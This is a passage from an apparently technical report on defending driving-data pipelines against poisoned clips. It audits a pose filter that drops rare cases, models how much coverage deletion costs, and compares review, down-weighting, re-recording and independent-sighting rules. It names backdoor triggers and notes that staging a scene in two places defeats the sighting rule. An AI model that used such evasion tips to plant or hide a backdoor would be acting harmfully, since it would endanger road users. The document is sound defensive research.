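Filters unrelated to poisoning can also remove rare cases. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Chandra Sekar and Vemula, 2026) studies a filter at Gritt Robotics, whose robots work among people building solar farms. Software detects each worker in an image and estimates the positions of their joints. The filter rejects a worker if the detection confidence is below 0.5 or the average uncertainty in the joint positions is above 150 millimetres. Of the 3,762 people left after filtering and the removal of near-duplicates, only 84 (2.2%) were kneeling, squatting or bent double.

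In their first audit, the researchers assigned each rejected person to the nearest group of poses. By this measure, low poses passed the filter at 0.32 times the rate of other poses. But the uncertain joints that caused a rejection also determined the pose label. If a pile of materials hides half of a standing worker, the software may reject the worker and also mistake the pose for kneeling. When the researchers added similar noise to reliable poses, a similar share were labeled as low. The first audit would therefore have labeled many rejected people as being in low poses even if the filter treated all poses equally.

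They then used four other clues to identify low poses. Each figure in the table is the pass rate for low poses divided by the pass rate for all other poses, so 1 would mean no difference.

| Clue | Relative pass rate |
|---|---|
| Shape of the box around the person | 0.26 |
| Vertical span of the estimated skeleton | 0.43–0.47 |
| Appearance of the person in the image | 0.50 |
| Estimated joints, with "up" judged from the surrounding scene | 0.66 |

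All four clues suggest that the filter rejects low poses more often. The box shape and the image appearance don't use the estimated joints, so they avoid the first audit's mistake. However, nobody has checked the clues by hand on the rejected people, and a standing worker who is partly hidden can also have a wide box.

If $s$ is the share of low poses after filtering and $\rho$ is their relative pass rate, their share before filtering was

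$$\frac{s}{s + \rho(1-s)}$$

With $s = 2.2\%$, the four clues imply an original share of about 3% to 8%. This range is rough because removing near-duplicates also changed the counts.

The rejected poses were also harder to detect. In simulated construction scenes, a person detector's detection rate was about 17 percentage points lower for workers in poses from the filtered dataset than for workers standing upright. A gap remained after the researchers matched the heights of the boxes around the workers.

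Agarwal and colleagues recommend keeping a valid box for training the person detector even if the joint estimates are too uncertain for other uses. They haven't tested whether this improves the detector. A driving developer could similarly use a suspicious clip to train the detector but not the model that chooses the car's actions. The detector could still learn the trigger, and the action model would be protected only if it didn't depend on the detector's features.

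Someone auditing a poison filter could repeat the first audit's mistake by using the filter's own representations to decide which deleted clips were rare. Maps, weather records or a separately trained model would be a more independent check.

### How many rare cases a fleet could lose

As an invented example, suppose a fleet has 10 million clips, including 1,000 poisons and 10,000 rare real cases. A filter flags 90% of the poisons, 90% of the rare real cases and 1% of everything else.

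| Kind of clip | In the dataset | Flagged | Left after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Rare real cases | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Everything else | 9,989,000 | 99,890 | 9,889,110 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 109,790 | 9,890,210 |

The sacrifice rate is only 1.1%, but the developer loses 90% of the rare real cases, or ten for every poison removed.

Deletion may not even weaken the attack much. The filter removes the same fraction of poisons and rare real cases, so there is still one poison for every ten rare real cases after filtering. Cutting the poisons from 1,000 to 100 could stop an attack that depends on their number, but not one that depends on their share among similar scenes.

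Flagging fewer ordinary clips wouldn't keep more rare real cases in the data. If the filter flagged only 0.1% of ordinary clips, the total flagged would fall to about 20,000, but 9,000 of those would still be rare real cases. To protect coverage, the filter has to flag a smaller fraction of rare real cases than of poisons.

### Alternatives to deleting flagged clips

Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data avoids deleting clips, but most of those models never see a given rare case. The developer could instead treat the flagged clips in one of four ways.

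One person reviewing all 109,790 flagged clips at one minute each would need about 1,830 hours, or roughly a year's work. Reviewers could quickly restore the ordinary clips, but for the other 9,900 they would need information from outside the images, such as police reports. Suppose that with this information they restore 8,000 of the 9,000 rare real cases and mistakenly restore 200 of the 900 poisons. Waymo's reviewers show that people can pick out unusual scenes, but there seem to be no measurements of how well people recognise staged ones.

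Instead of removing the flagged clips, the developer could down-weight them, for example by multiplying their loss by 0.1. This reduces the influence of poisons and rare real cases equally. It helps only if the model needs less training to learn the rare cases than to learn the trigger, and even then a model that trains for long enough may learn both.

The closest tests are of methods that limit gradients or add noise, and their results aren't encouraging. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested such a defence on vehicle path prediction and found that it barely reduced the attack success rate. Yang and colleagues note that such methods often lower accuracy significantly. Wang and colleagues found that adding noise to the shared model stopped the backdoor but lowered accuracy more on the rare planes than on ordinary test images.

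The developer's own staff could recreate and record a scene without the suspicious object, such as an overturned lorry with no orange barrel beside it. This restores coverage with trusted data and weakens the link between the barrel and the lorry. But recreating thousands of scenes would be expensive, and some, such as a flock of birds crossing the road, are hard to stage.

There is some evidence that extra examples from honest sources help. When Wang and colleagues gave honest participants half of the rare examples, with correct labels, the attack became weaker but remained fairly effective. Simulation would be cheaper than recreating real scenes, but Agarwal and colleagues haven't tested whether training on their simulated workers improves detection on real sites.

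**Independent sightings.** The developer could hold a flagged clip back until an unrelated car records a similar scene somewhere else. Suppose each kind of scene turns up at random in unrelated places, with an average of $\lambda$ places during the collection period. The chance that a genuine clip from one place has a match from another is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda}$$

This is 63% when $\lambda$ is 1 and 86% when it is 2, so collecting data for twice as long would recover many more clips. But some genuine scenes will never recur, and those may be the single examples that a model needs, according to Feldman's theory.

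The rule also depends on what counts as a match. If any overturned lorry counts, genuine accidents elsewhere would clear the staged clips, so the match has to include whatever made the clip suspicious, such as the barrel. Even then, an attacker could defeat the rule by staging the scene in two places. Requiring more sightings would force the attacker to stage the scene in more places, but it would also exclude more genuine scenes. Nobody seems to have tested this rule on staged scenes. Multi-Krum had a somewhat similar effect by accident, because it accepted participants with rare data only if several appeared together.

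The table applies these assumptions to the invented fleet. For independent sightings, we assume that $\lambda$ is 1, each genuine clip comes from a different place, and the attacker used only one place.

| Response to flagged clips | Poisons left | Rare real cases left | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them all | 100 | 1,000 | Lost coverage |
| Human review | 300 | 9,000 | About 1,830 hours of work |
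| Down-weight to 0.1 | Equivalent to 190 | Equivalent to 1,900 | Slower learning of rare cases |
| Delete, then re-record | 100 | 1,500 | Recreating 500 scenes |
| Independent sightings | 100 | About 6,700 | Delay, and loss of scenes that don't recur |

A developer could also combine these responses. They could first hold back all the flagged clips and send the fleet a classifier that looks for similar scenes, like the one in Tesla's patent. Matches from unrelated places would clear about 5,700 of the 9,000 rare real cases. If software could also recognise and restore the ordinary clips, reviewers would have about 4,200 clips left to check, which would take 70 hours instead of 1,830. About one in five of those clips would be a poison, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of all the flagged clips. The developer could then re-record only the scenes that matter for safety and that the reviewers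 can't classify.
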